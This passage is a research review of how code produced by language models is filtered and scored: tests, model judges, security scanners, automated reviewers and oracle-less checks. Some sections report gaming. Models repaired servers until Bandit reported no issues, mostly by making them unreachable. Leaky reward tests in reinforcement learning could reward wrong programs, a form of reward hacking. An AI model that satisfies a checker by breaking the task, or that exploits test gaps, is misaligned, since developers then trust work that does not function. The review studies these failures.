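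A change of tasks is harder to correct. Lin and colleagues attribute the trouble with review comments to the variety of reviewers' requests, which made the test examples unlike those used to fit the curve. Fixes for a set list of bug patterns varied much less. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its acceptance threshold on held-out data but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee under such shifts. The practical safeguard is to label a fresh sample whenever the generating model or the kind of task changes.

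### Calibrated to the tests or to the truth

All of these methods calibrate a score to its labels, so the resulting probability depends on which label is chosen. In Lin and colleagues' vulnerability repair experiments, Llama-3.1-70B's repairs matched the developer's code exactly 9.7% of the time, but 72.9% passed a static analysis tool's checks. The same repair could therefore have a well-calibrated probability near 10% if the label is an exact match and near 73% if the label is passing the tool's checks.

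Test-based labels have a smaller version of this problem. Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct programs and accept 20% of wrong ones, as in the earlier examples, and a scorer's probabilities are exactly right. Of the programs it scores at 0.95, the tests would pass 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 86.5%. Of those it scores at 0.05, they would pass 23.5%. The scorer would appear overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones, and Platt scaling fitted to these labels would make its correct probabilities wrong.

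The Rogan-Gladen correction can correct for this in each bin if the tests' error rates are the same in every bin, but they may not be. A patch that handles the reported case and misses a related one can pass the tests and also get a high score from the judge, especially if the judge was trained on the tests' verdicts. Wrong patches with high scores would then pass the tests more often than other wrong patches, and the top bin would appear to contain more correct patches than it does.

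Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks with better tests. *Aletheia* uses only contest problems whose tests accept more than 90% of known correct submissions and reject more than 90% of wrong ones. Shum and colleagues dropped training tasks that no attempt had solved, since unfair tests are a common reason for every attempt failing. This also removes tasks that are merely hard, which raises the base rate of correct solutions in the training data.

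Disagreements between a judge and the tests can also help locate the bad labels. Raghavendra and colleagues' checklist scores had an AUC of 0.886 against the tests. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, they gave GPT-5 the reference patch and the tests and had it rate the failed checklist items. It rated 54% of the items as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were mostly redundant or too specific. No person checked these ratings, and some "useful" items concerned the structure of the change, so the figure doesn't mean that 54% of the patches were wrong.

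Label errors also carry over into formal guarantees. A selective filter fitted to SWE-bench labels might guarantee that at most 10% of accepted patches fail the tests. Yu and colleagues found that a fifth of leading agents' passing patches were wrong. At that rate, if exactly 90% of the accepted patches pass, between 18% and 28% of the accepted patches are wrong, depending on how many of the failing ones are correct.

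## What filtering does to training data and trained models

Someone who only runs the code a filter accepts cares mainly about the filter's precision. A developer who trains another model on that code also has to consider what the filter removed, because the new model learns only from what is left.

### How much code survives

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for contest problems, generated a very large number of programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. About 99% failed, and on roughly one problem in ten, no program passed. This loss was acceptable because AlphaCode needed only ten programs to submit to a contest.

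Recent projects that build training data keep more, though the share varies widely. *ExecVerify* (2026) checks only that a program runs on a given input without an error, a timeout or an overlong output. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) ran contest solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 on up to 50 tests per problem. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) teaches models to use private code libraries and tests synthetic examples written by three models. *PrivCode++* (2026) generates synthetic code from private code under a formal privacy guarantee and drops whatever fails to compile or run.

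| Source | What a candidate had to do | Survival share |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | Pass the example tests | about 1% |
| *ExecVerify* | Run cleanly on an original or a mutated input | 84% and 80% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Pass up to 50 tests | 34% |
| *To See is Not to Master* | Pass generated tests, if syntactically valid | 15% to 44% |
| *PrivCode++*, three generators | Compile and run | 6%, 43% and 66% |

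These shares depend on the candidates as much as on the filter, as the survival formula implies. The last row shows this most clearly, since the same check kept about ten times as much code from the best generator as from the worst.

### Harder tests and more tests

The most detailed experiments on filtered training data come from the AI company Cohere. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Cohere's existing Command 7B model on different sets of examples. DeepSeek-V3 usually wrote the problems, solutions and tests. In most experiments, each training set had 70,000 of these synthetic examples, plus 70,000 public samples of contest-style code and a little non-code text. The researchers trained on each set three times and averaged the share of problems solved in one attempt over six benchmarks.

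They compared three ways of having a model write the tests:

- For minimal tests, the model sees only the problem.
- For structured tests, it also sees a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and looks for edge cases they miss.
- For contrastive tests, it sees several solutions and writes tests that at least one of them fails.

Filtering with structured tests instead of minimal ones raised the trained model's score by 3 points, and contrastive tests added another point. The best model scored 7 points higher than the original Command 7B, though some of that gain may come from the public code. Ficek and colleagues found that models write worse tests when the prompt includes a solution. The structured prompt includes one, but it also includes earlier tests and an instruction to cover what they miss, which may outweigh the harm.

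Requiring a candidate to pass two tests of the same kind instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Another Cohere model rated the difficulty of each surviving problem, and the share it rated hard fell as the number of required tests rose.

Even a perfect filter keeps more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. If a model solves easy problems 80% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and writes the same number of solutions to each, eight ninths of the correct solutions are to easy problems. Faulty tests make the imbalance worse. Suppose a generated test wrongly rejects a correct program 5% of the time on easy problems and 25% of the time on hard ones. With one test, the filter keeps 95% of the correct easy programs and 75% of the correct hard ones. If programs must pass four independent tests, it keeps 81% and 32%.

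Filtering out hard problems seems to make the trained model worse. Gureja and colleagues built two training sets of equal size, one with 40% hard and 20% easy problems and the other with the reverse. To find enough hard examples, they accepted any solution that passed at least 60% of its tests. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher on average, a bigger difference than any they got by changing the tests.

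### What a fixed training-set size hides

Every training set has 70,000 synthetic examples, so the researchers can compare the quality of the examples without the effect of quantity. But this comparison doesn't show how many more candidates they would have to generate when the survival share is low. Getting *n* examples from a filter with survival share *s* takes *n*/*s* candidates. For 70,000 examples, that is about 83,000 candidates at a survival share of 84%, 470,000 at 15% and 7 million at 1%.

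The main comparisons in the Cohere paper omit the share of candidates that survived filtering, so they don't show whether the extra point from contrastive tests required slightly more candidates or several times as many. A developer would want to know this before adopting the tests.

When a team can generate only a fixed number of candidates, a stricter filter leaves it with a smaller training set. Ahmad and colleagues found that their models kept improving as the training data grew from 25,000 to 737,000 samples, with the largest gains coming from new, varied and difficult problems. A strict filter that produces better models than a looser one when the training sets are the same size could therefore produce worse models if it discards two thirds of the data.

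### Accepting programs that fail a few tests

One way to keep more code is to accept programs that pass most of their tests. Gureja and colleagues tried thresholds from 10% to 100% and got the best results at 60% to 80% in most programming languages. They report a gain of 2 to 4 points from looser thresholds or from model judges.

The gain from lowering the threshold depends on the tests. On LBPP, a set of difficult problems written by people, lowering it to 70% raised the model's score by about 1 point with structured tests but reduced it by half a point with minimal ones. The paper's summary reports a larger gain of 2 to 4 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even with strong tests.

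A looser threshold recovers correct programs that faulty tests reject, but it can also admit many wrong ones. If each of ten tests has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, that program passes all ten only 60% of the time but passes at least seven over 99% of the time. A wrong program that fails on 30% of inputs passes all ten 3% of the time and at least seven 65% of the time. The looser rule is therefore a poor one for code that someone will run, but it may still suit training data if models can learn something from mostly correct programs.

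The minimal tests were bad enough that it was worth rescuing some of the programs they rejected. Programmers reviewed the tests for 300 Python programs, 200 that the tests had accepted and 100 that they had rejected. They judged only 21% of the tests correct and complete, and 54% correct but incomplete. Of the rejected programs, 49% passed new tests written by junior experts. This 49% isn't a false rejection rate, and the experts' tests could have gaps too. But agreement between the generated tests and the experts' tests was close to chance, at 0.07. If the 49% and the 0.07 refer to the same expert tests, about 57% of the accepted programs would have passed them, only slightly more than the rejected programs.

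Gureja and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which picked one attempt per problem that they judged correct. Models trained on these attempts did about as well as the one trained on code filtered by structured tests, although only a third of the selected data overlapped.

### Reinforcement learning with better tests

Filtering removes examples before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the tests instead reward or penalise each new attempt. Three studies compared the same model trained with weaker and stronger tests.

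*HARDTESTGEN* trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, using either the TACO tests or the more accurate HardTests. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with tests from CodeContests or CodeContests+. *Themis* used a language model to write programs that generate and validate test inputs, then cut each suite to about 20 tests that still caught most errors. The best Themis suites caught about 95% of a set of wrong programs, compared with 89% for the original TACO tests. The paper doesn't report what percentage of correct programs passed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The Themis figures are averages over three benchmarks, and the others come from LiveCodeBench.

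| Model and measure | Before this training | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HARDTESTGEN*, one attempt | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| *HARDTESTGEN*, ten attempts | 56.2 | 57.1 | 64.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, medium problems | – | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, hard problems | – | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

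Stronger tests gave better results in every row, but most of the differences are small. *HARDTESTGEN* used only 105 problems, so its 2.5-point lead on single attempts amounts to two or three problems. The lead with ten attempts, about eight problems, is more convincing. Ye and colleagues advertise gains of 3% to 5%, but those are relative to the models before training. Over the original TACO tests, the gain for their four models was between 0.8 and 1.8 points. (For one of them the paper prints an average of 56.7, but its components give 53.9.)

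The gain from CodeContests+ may not come entirely from better tests. Wang and colleagues state that both runs used the same problems, but they describe the improved run as using only problems whose tests correctly classified at least 90% of correct submissions and at least 90% of wrong ones. If the other run used the full original dataset, the choice of problems could explain part of the difference.

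A model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, so tests that reject almost every correct program mainly waste computation. This is why replacing the CodeContests tests, which did so on thousands of problems, helped so little. Tests that are too lenient can have the same effect. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, nearly every attempt soon earned the full reward, and the model ended half a point below where it had started. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the average by 1 point, and generating new tests with Themis added another 1.1.

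Developers can look for overly strict tests before training. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) runs its generated tests on solutions known to be correct, removes tests that those solutions fail or time out on, and then filters whole problems.

### A reward suite that accepts wrong programs

The studies above compare test suites that differ in several ways. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked specifically at false acceptances and preregistered the design and success criteria for the main analysis.

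Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps, with everything else kept the same. Zhang then tested both versions on 292 new tasks, scoring their programs with the larger kind of test suite.

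The version trained on the leaky tests finished 0.20 percentage points behind. The 95% upper bound on its deficit was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both versions had improved by about 2 points, so failed training doesn't explain the small gap. The scoring also used the type of tests the other version had trained on, which favoured that version and makes the small deficit more persuasive.

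During training, about 15% of the programs rewarded for passing the leaky tests failed the larger suite, and this share didn't grow. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that failed and concluded that 48% were wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as invalid inputs, time limits or mistakes in the larger suite. Counting every failure as a false acceptance would therefore have roughly doubled the apparent number of wrong programs.

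The training method helps explain why the errors did so little damage. If a group of attempts includes both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. The reward goes entirely to wrong programs only when none of the accepted programs in the group is correct. Judged by the larger test suite, this happened in 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program. The models also made many of the same mistakes before training, which suggests that the leaky tests rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

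A small audit before training predicted which tasks would have the most false acceptances. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false acceptances during training. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false acceptances.

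The experiment can't show that leaky tests are harmless in general. It used small models, short tasks and brief training, and it couldn't reliably detect a loss between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Zhang repeated the design with two other models of similar size and extended training to 800 steps, again without finding growth. But for one of those models, the longer run had a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise in the error share. More capable models might find and exploit gaps that these models never reached. The artificial errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* sometimes ruined training, and so did the poorly calibrated scorer that Shum and colleagues used as a reward. Zhang's experiment also wasn't designed to measure the harm from false rejections.

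### Strict filters against loose ones

The best evidence against strict filtering comes from Ahmad and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on all 445,618 of their contest solutions, on the 151,251 that passed the tests, and on an equal number that failed. The model trained on all the solutions solved 54.1% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 47.0% for the one trained on passing solutions and 52.3% for the one trained on failing solutions.

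Ahmad and colleagues point out that the failing solutions came from harder problems. Each example also contained DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which may be useful even when the final program has a bug. Some of the failing solutions may also have been correct, because the tests came from CodeContests, whose test suites often reject correct programs. The paper describes these solutions as ones that "fail all tests". If that means each failed every test and not just one, mislabelling would matter less. On a separate CodeContests benchmark, models trained on the passing and failing sets scored almost the same, 15.3% and 15.5%.

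According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the team behind the OpenThoughts3 dataset also found little benefit in filtering. The team tried several filters and found none significantly better than keeping every answer.

The case for strict filters is strongest when the problems stay the same. Gureja and colleagues collected one mostly passing and one mostly failing solution to each of about 41,000 problems. A model trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher than one trained on the failing solutions. *HARDTESTGEN* made a similar comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to 4,989 problems. On single attempts, the model trained on correct solutions scored 36.0%, the one trained on wrong solutions 34.0%, and the one trained on a random mix 32.8%. The random mix should have scored between the other two, so differences of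 this size are partly noise. All three models also scored lower on single attempts than Qwen3-4B had before fine-tuning, so in that case even perfect filtering would not have justified the training. With ten attempts, however, the model trained on correct solutions reached 60.0%, compared with 56.2% before fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Same problems | Same size | Better training set, on single attempts |
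|---|---|---|---|
| Gureja and colleagues, passing or failing | Yes | Yes | Passing, by 3 points |
| *HARDTESTGEN*, passing or failing | Yes | Yes | Passing, by 2 points |
| Ahmad and colleagues, passing or failing | No | Yes | Failing, by 5.3 points |
| Ahmad and colleagues, passing or everything | No | No | Everything, by 7.1 points |

Separating the comparisons this way resolves most of the apparent conflict. A correct solution is better training material than a wrong one to the same problem, but filtering the whole pool also changes which problems the model trains on, and that can matter more. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which trains models to produce more varied solutions, is a partial exception. Filtering its training data for correctness improved single-attempt results on all three benchmarks, despite leaving fewer examples, but barely changed how many problems the model could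 solve at least once in many attempts.

These results suggest filtering within each problem instead of across the whole pool. A developer could keep the best one or two attempts at every problem and generate more attempts at problems where none passed. If a problem still has no passing solution, Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that keeping a failed attempt may be better than keeping none, at least when it includes the reasoning. None of these studies compares this approach with an ordinary filter using the same total compute to generate code.

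## Security scanners and automated reviewers used as filters

A program can pass every functional test and still be vulnerable to attack, because functional tests rarely include hostile input. Security scanners look for the flaws those tests miss. Automated reviewers are language models that comment on proposed code changes, looking for ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

### How a scanner matches code

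A scanner has a list of rules, each describing code that often causes a particular weakness. The C function `strcpy`, for example, copies text into a block of memory without checking that it fits. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) shows a simple rule for it, of the kind used in a scanner that Meta built:

```
strcpy\([^,]+,\s*[^)]+\)
```

This is a regular expression, a template for text, and it matches any ordinary call to `strcpy`. It rightly flags this function:

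```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

A name of 16 or more characters overwrites whatever lies next to `buf` in memory, and an attacker who chooses the name may be able to exploit that. The rule also flags this function, which is safe:

```c
void greet_guest(void) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, "guest");
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
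}
```

Here the text is always "guest", which needs six of the 16 bytes. The rule would also miss a version of `greet` that had the same flaw but copied the name one character at a time in a loop instead of calling `strcpy`.

More elaborate scanners have the same problem. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested a CodeQL rule on programs that check whether a web address belongs to a trusted site. The rule looks for a few unreliable ways of comparing text. It caught two unsafe programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a safe one.

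### CodeShield and the Insecure Code Detector

Meta's CodeShield scans model-generated code before it reaches the user. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes it as a filter that blocks whatever looks insecure, with a first pass that takes under 60 milliseconds. CodeShield covers seven programming languages.

CodeShield's rules come from Meta's Insecure Code Detector. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, describe 189 rules for 50 types of weakness in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Rust, Python, Java and PHP. To test the detector, they labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand, 400 in all. Of the outputs it flagged, 96% were insecure (precision). It flagged 79% of the insecure outputs (recall), so its false acceptance rate was 21%.

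The detector's false rejection rate was roughly 2%, though neither figure measures it directly. This estimate assumes that the detector flagged about 30% of the labelled sample, as it did of model outputs across the whole benchmark. It would then have flagged about 120 programs, five of them wrongly, and missed about 31 insecure ones. Subtracting the insecure programs, both caught and missed, leaves about 254 secure ones, of which it wrongly flagged five.

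These results probably overstate the detector's accuracy. Bhatt and colleagues built the test prompts by running the detector on open-source code and asking models to write something similar to what it had flagged, so the sample probably contains few weaknesses that the detector has no rule for. The detector also targets risky practices whether or not anyone could exploit them, so a labeller might count even the flag on `greet_guest` as correct. When Peng and colleagues ran the benchmark's original insecure snippets through the detector again, it flagged only 562 of 1,916, because many were incomplete.

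Other scanners did much worse on a different sample. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers labeled 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets one weakness. The reviewers looked only for that weakness and found it in 39% of the programs. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

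| Scanner | Precision of flags | Recall | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure Code Detector (Meta's sample) | 96% | 79% | about 2% |
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% | 32% |
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Semgrep and CodeQL both flag it | 76% | 30% | 6% |

Semgrep classified only 65% of the programs correctly. It passed 60% of them, close to the 61% that were secure, because its false alarms and misses were about equally common and cancelled out in the total. Keeping only the programs that Semgrep passed would have raised the share of secure programs from 61% to about 70%. Using CodeQL the same way would have raised it to 68%.

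### When one program in a hundred has the flaw

All of these samples contain many insecure programs. A particular flaw may be far rarer in everyday output. If it is, most alarms are false even if the scanner is good. At its best, the Insecure Code Detector has a recall of 79% and flags 2% of safe programs. Given 10,000 programs of which 1% have the flaw, it would correctly flag about 79 and falsely flag about 198.

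| | Has the flaw | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 79 | 198 | 277 |
| Not flagged | 21 | 9,702 | 9,723 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 277 alarms, 198 (71%) are false, compared with 4% in Meta's sample. The difference comes entirely from the base rate. To regain 96% precision, the scanner could flag at most about one safe program in 3,000. With Semgrep's error rates from the previous table, over 98% of the alarms would be false.

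Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system discards flagged code and generates a replacement, the filter is worthwhile: it loses 2% of the safe programs and cuts the share with the flaw from 1% to 0.2%. If a person has to investigate every alarm, they will check three or four programs for each real flaw and may stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Scanner verdicts against attacks on the running program

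Attacking a program is a more direct way to find out whether it is insecure. CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages, each with functional tests and security tests. The security tests run the program on hostile input and check for harm, such as a memory error or a run that never finishes. Peng and colleagues checked each task's tests against two reference solutions, a secure one that passes everything and an insecure one that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses CWEval partly because code fails only for what it does, not for resembling a vulnerable pattern.

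*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole web servers by attacking them. Security experts wrote attacks for 28 kinds of application, and models then built the applications in 14 programming frameworks. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs from each of 11 models, all now old. As with ordinary tests, a program can pass and still be flawed, so the share of programs that survive the attacks is only an upper limit on the share that are secure.

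*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, November 2026) compared two scanners, Semgrep and the Python tool Bandit, with checks of this kind. The table covers working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the paper's three models. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

| Benchmark | Evidence of insecurity | Insecure programs | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
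|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62% | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench (Python tasks) | Attacks | 41% | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | Model judge | 45% | 94% | 86% |

On all three benchmarks, a flag was weak evidence of whether a program was insecure. The 94% recall on RiskyPy is misleading because the scanners flagged nearly every program; the benchmark's makers had chosen tasks whose solutions scanners flag. RiskyPy's labels are also the least reliable of the three. Two experts who labelled 50 of its programs agreed on only 33, and the model judge agreed with each expert slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

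On BaxBench, the scanners flagged secure programs slightly more often than exploitable ones. One cause is a Semgrep rule that flags servers for listening on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets other machines connect. BaxBench requires programs to use this address so that its tests can reach the server.

Attacks can't simply replace scanners as filters. Experts could write the BaxBench attacks in advance because every server for a given task has the same interface, whereas a scanner works on code that nobody has seen before. For such code, attack-based benchmarks are more useful for testing the scanner.

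### Programs that are secure because they don't work

An empty function has no vulnerabilities, so a filter or benchmark that scores only security will score it higher than a working program with a vulnerability. A model trained or selected on that score may learn to avoid the task.

Peng and colleagues found signs of this in SafeCoder, a training method meant to make models write safer code. Its developers had measured security and functionality on separate sets of tasks, and a small Code Llama model appeared to write much more secure code without losing any ability. On CWEval, which tests both on the same tasks, the share of the model's programs that worked fell from 31% to 15% after the training, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 14% to 7%. Among the working programs, 48% were secure after the training, compared with 45% before it.

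Lunghi and colleagues produced a more extreme case by feeding scanner alerts back to the model. In one method, the model receives each Semgrep alert while it is still writing the program. In another, it repairs the finished program until Bandit reports no issues. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench.

| Method | Program works | An attack succeeds | Works and no attack succeeds |
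|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 65.9% | 32.1% | 38.9% |
| Semgrep alerts during writing | 48.0% | 22.2% | 28.6% |
| Repair until Bandit is silent | 2.4% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

No attacks succeeded with the last method, but it usually changed the address on which the server listens, so legitimate users couldn't reach the server either. The Semgrep method had the same problem, despite a prompt to put the task's requirements first. The three models together removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases. A developer can ignore a false alarm, but these models usually changed working code in response to one.

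Alerts helped in some cases. On RiskyPy, the Semgrep method raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and were judged secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, though asking the model to criticize its own work, without a scanner, reached 63.5%. Scoring the results with the scanners would have exaggerated the benefit. Four scanner-based methods, each tried on three models, significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but significantly increased the share that worked and were judged secure in only two.

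### What developers do with automated comments

The model judges discussed earlier were tested on code with known labels. Code reviewed in daily use has no such labels, so companies usually report how often developers act on an automated reviewer's comments.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that can search the whole project and run code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

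The team deliberately accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Let *P* be the chance that a comment is right, *S* the cost it saves if so, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the extra harm of a false alarm. By their formula, the expected value of a comment is *PS* − *V* − (1 − *P*)*F*, which is positive when

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

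Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 10 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A style comment that saves only 5 minutes is never worth making, because checking it takes just as long.

Other studies define success differently. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company adopted 73.8% of a bot's comments, while the average time to close a pull request rose from just under six hours to over eight. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (July 2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on public Python projects. They counted how often someone marked the discussion as resolved and used a language model to sort the comments by subject. The last column below combines the two results.

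| Reviewer | Comments | Marked resolved | Resolved and about a functional defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 73% | 13% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67% | 59% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 55% | 49% |

Copilot has the highest resolution rate of the three, but most of its resolved comments concern documentation, style or alternative approaches, so someone who wants a filter for bugs would rank them differently.

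Comments can be resolved without a fault being repaired, and valid comments can stay unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that were still open and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them and rejected it as incorrect in only 67.

The opposite error, treating a bug as fixed when it remains, may be more serious. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. Reformatting the line makes the review comment "outdated", though the bug remains. A later fix might reject −3 and still accept zero. In artificial revision histories of small programs, a rule that treated a changed line as a repair wrongly marked the bug as fixed in 73% of the cases where it was still present. Those histories don't show how often this happens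 in real projects, but companies do use such measures. ByteDance, for example, tracks an "Outdated Rate" for its own reviewer (*BitsAI-CR*, 2025).

### The faults that acceptance rates leave out

Even a perfect record of which comments led to real repairs would show only how useful the comments are. It would omit any fault the reviewer missed, because a missed fault produces no comment to accept or reject.

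The acceptance rate of a reviewer's comments does not determine what share of faulty pull requests it catches, as an example based on OpenAI's figures shows. Suppose that the reviewer checks 10,000 pull requests by Codex and makes one comment on each of 3,600, and that the 46% of comments that lead to a change all identify real faults. The reviewer has then caught 1,656 faulty pull requests. If 5% of the 6,400 without comments are also faulty, it has missed 320 and caught 84% of the faulty pull requests. If 20% are faulty, it has missed 1,280 and caught 56%.

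Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the set excludes faults that nobody had noticed. Within this set, the reviewer found a smaller share of the faults in Codex's code than of those in human code, which is a concern for anyone using it to filter AI-written code. The team also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes. That measure would reflect missed faults, but they give no numbers for it.

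Measuring how many faults a reviewer misses requires either planting known faults or having people examine a random sample of the changes that received no comment. Users have reason to want this measured. In a developer survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent complaint was that AI comments were incomplete, and 54% of respondents saw this at least half the time. Often no person reviews the code either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents, and only agents had reviewed another 23%.

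## Checking code when no reference exists

Every error rate so far depends on a trusted judgement of which programs are correct, usually made with the help of a reference solution. Most requests to a coding model don't include a reference solution, since a user who already had a correct program wouldn't need to ask. Several substitutes exist, and they miss different mistakes.

### The oracle problem

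For many programs, it is easy to produce inputs but hard to say what the output should be. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey decades of attempts to deal with this difficulty. In the extreme case, which they take from the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, people write a program to find an answer, so nobody has the answer to compare it with. Examples include a program that computes more digits of π than anyone has before, and a search engine, because nobody has the full list of pages that a query should return.

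Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A sound oracle has a false acceptance rate of zero, and a complete one has a false rejection rate of zero. They note that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

The easiest oracle to use is a check for crashes. A program that crashes on a valid input is wrong whatever its task, so this check catches the version of `distinct` that fails on an empty list. But it accepts every program that runs to the end. An older version of a program can also serve as an oracle for behaviour that isn't supposed to change, but this doesn't help with new code.

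### What disagreement between programs proves

A second program written independently for the same task can stand in for the reference. If the task allows only one output for an input and the two programs return different ones, at least one program is wrong, even if nobody knows the right output. The Airbus A310's wing-flap control system used this principle. It ran two programs on separate processors and disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart.

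Agreement between two programs doesn't prove that either is correct. For example, if both treat every year divisible by four as a leap year, they will both wrongly report that 1900 was a leap year.

Comparing outputs directly also works only when a single output is valid. Two correct versions of `distinct` can return the same items in different orders, and a direct comparison would report an error. The comparison has to ignore differences the task allows, in this case by sorting both outputs first.

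### Incoherence, a floor on the error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn disagreement into a number. A model writes several programs for a task, and its incoherence on that task is the chance that two of them, drawn at random, return different outputs on a random input:

*I* = P(Π₁(*X*) ≠ Π₂(*X*))

Π₁ and Π₂ are the two programs and *X* is the input. The error *E* is the chance that a single program returns something other than the one correct output. When two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most 2*E*. Therefore

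*I* ≤ 2*E*, or equivalently *E* ≥ *I*/2

Suppose that on some input seven of ten programs return 0 and three return 1. Two random draws, with replacement, disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so the error on that input is at least 21%. The real figure is 30% if the seven are right, 70% if the three are right and 100% if nobody is. (One can do a little better than the formula here. At most one group can be right, so the error is at least the share of programs outside the largest group, which is 30%.)

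Incoherence sets only a lower bound on error. If 1,000 random comparisons find no disagreement, the rule of three puts the programs' incoherence below about 0.3%, but their error could still be as high as 100%.

Valentin and colleagues tested the incoherence measure on 16 models, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. They computed incoherence from the programs alone, then used the benchmarks' reference solutions to find the true error.

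| Average over 16 models | Mostly Basic Programming Problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error, all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Error, tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |
| Tasks with some error on which programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |

Disagreement between programs revealed about two thirds of the tasks on which the model made mistakes. Keeping only the tasks without disagreement more than halved the error on HumanEval but cut it by little more than a third on the other benchmark. Flaws in that benchmark may explain some of the remaining error. When a task's description is vague or its reference solution is faulty, ten programs can agree with one another and meet the description, yet still differ from the reference.

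The paper reports no false positives, which follows from the bound as long as each input has one valid output. But this claim applies to tasks rather than individual programs, because disagreement shows that at least one program in the batch is wrong without identifying which. In the example above, a filter that discarded the whole batch might remove seven correct programs along with three wrong ones.

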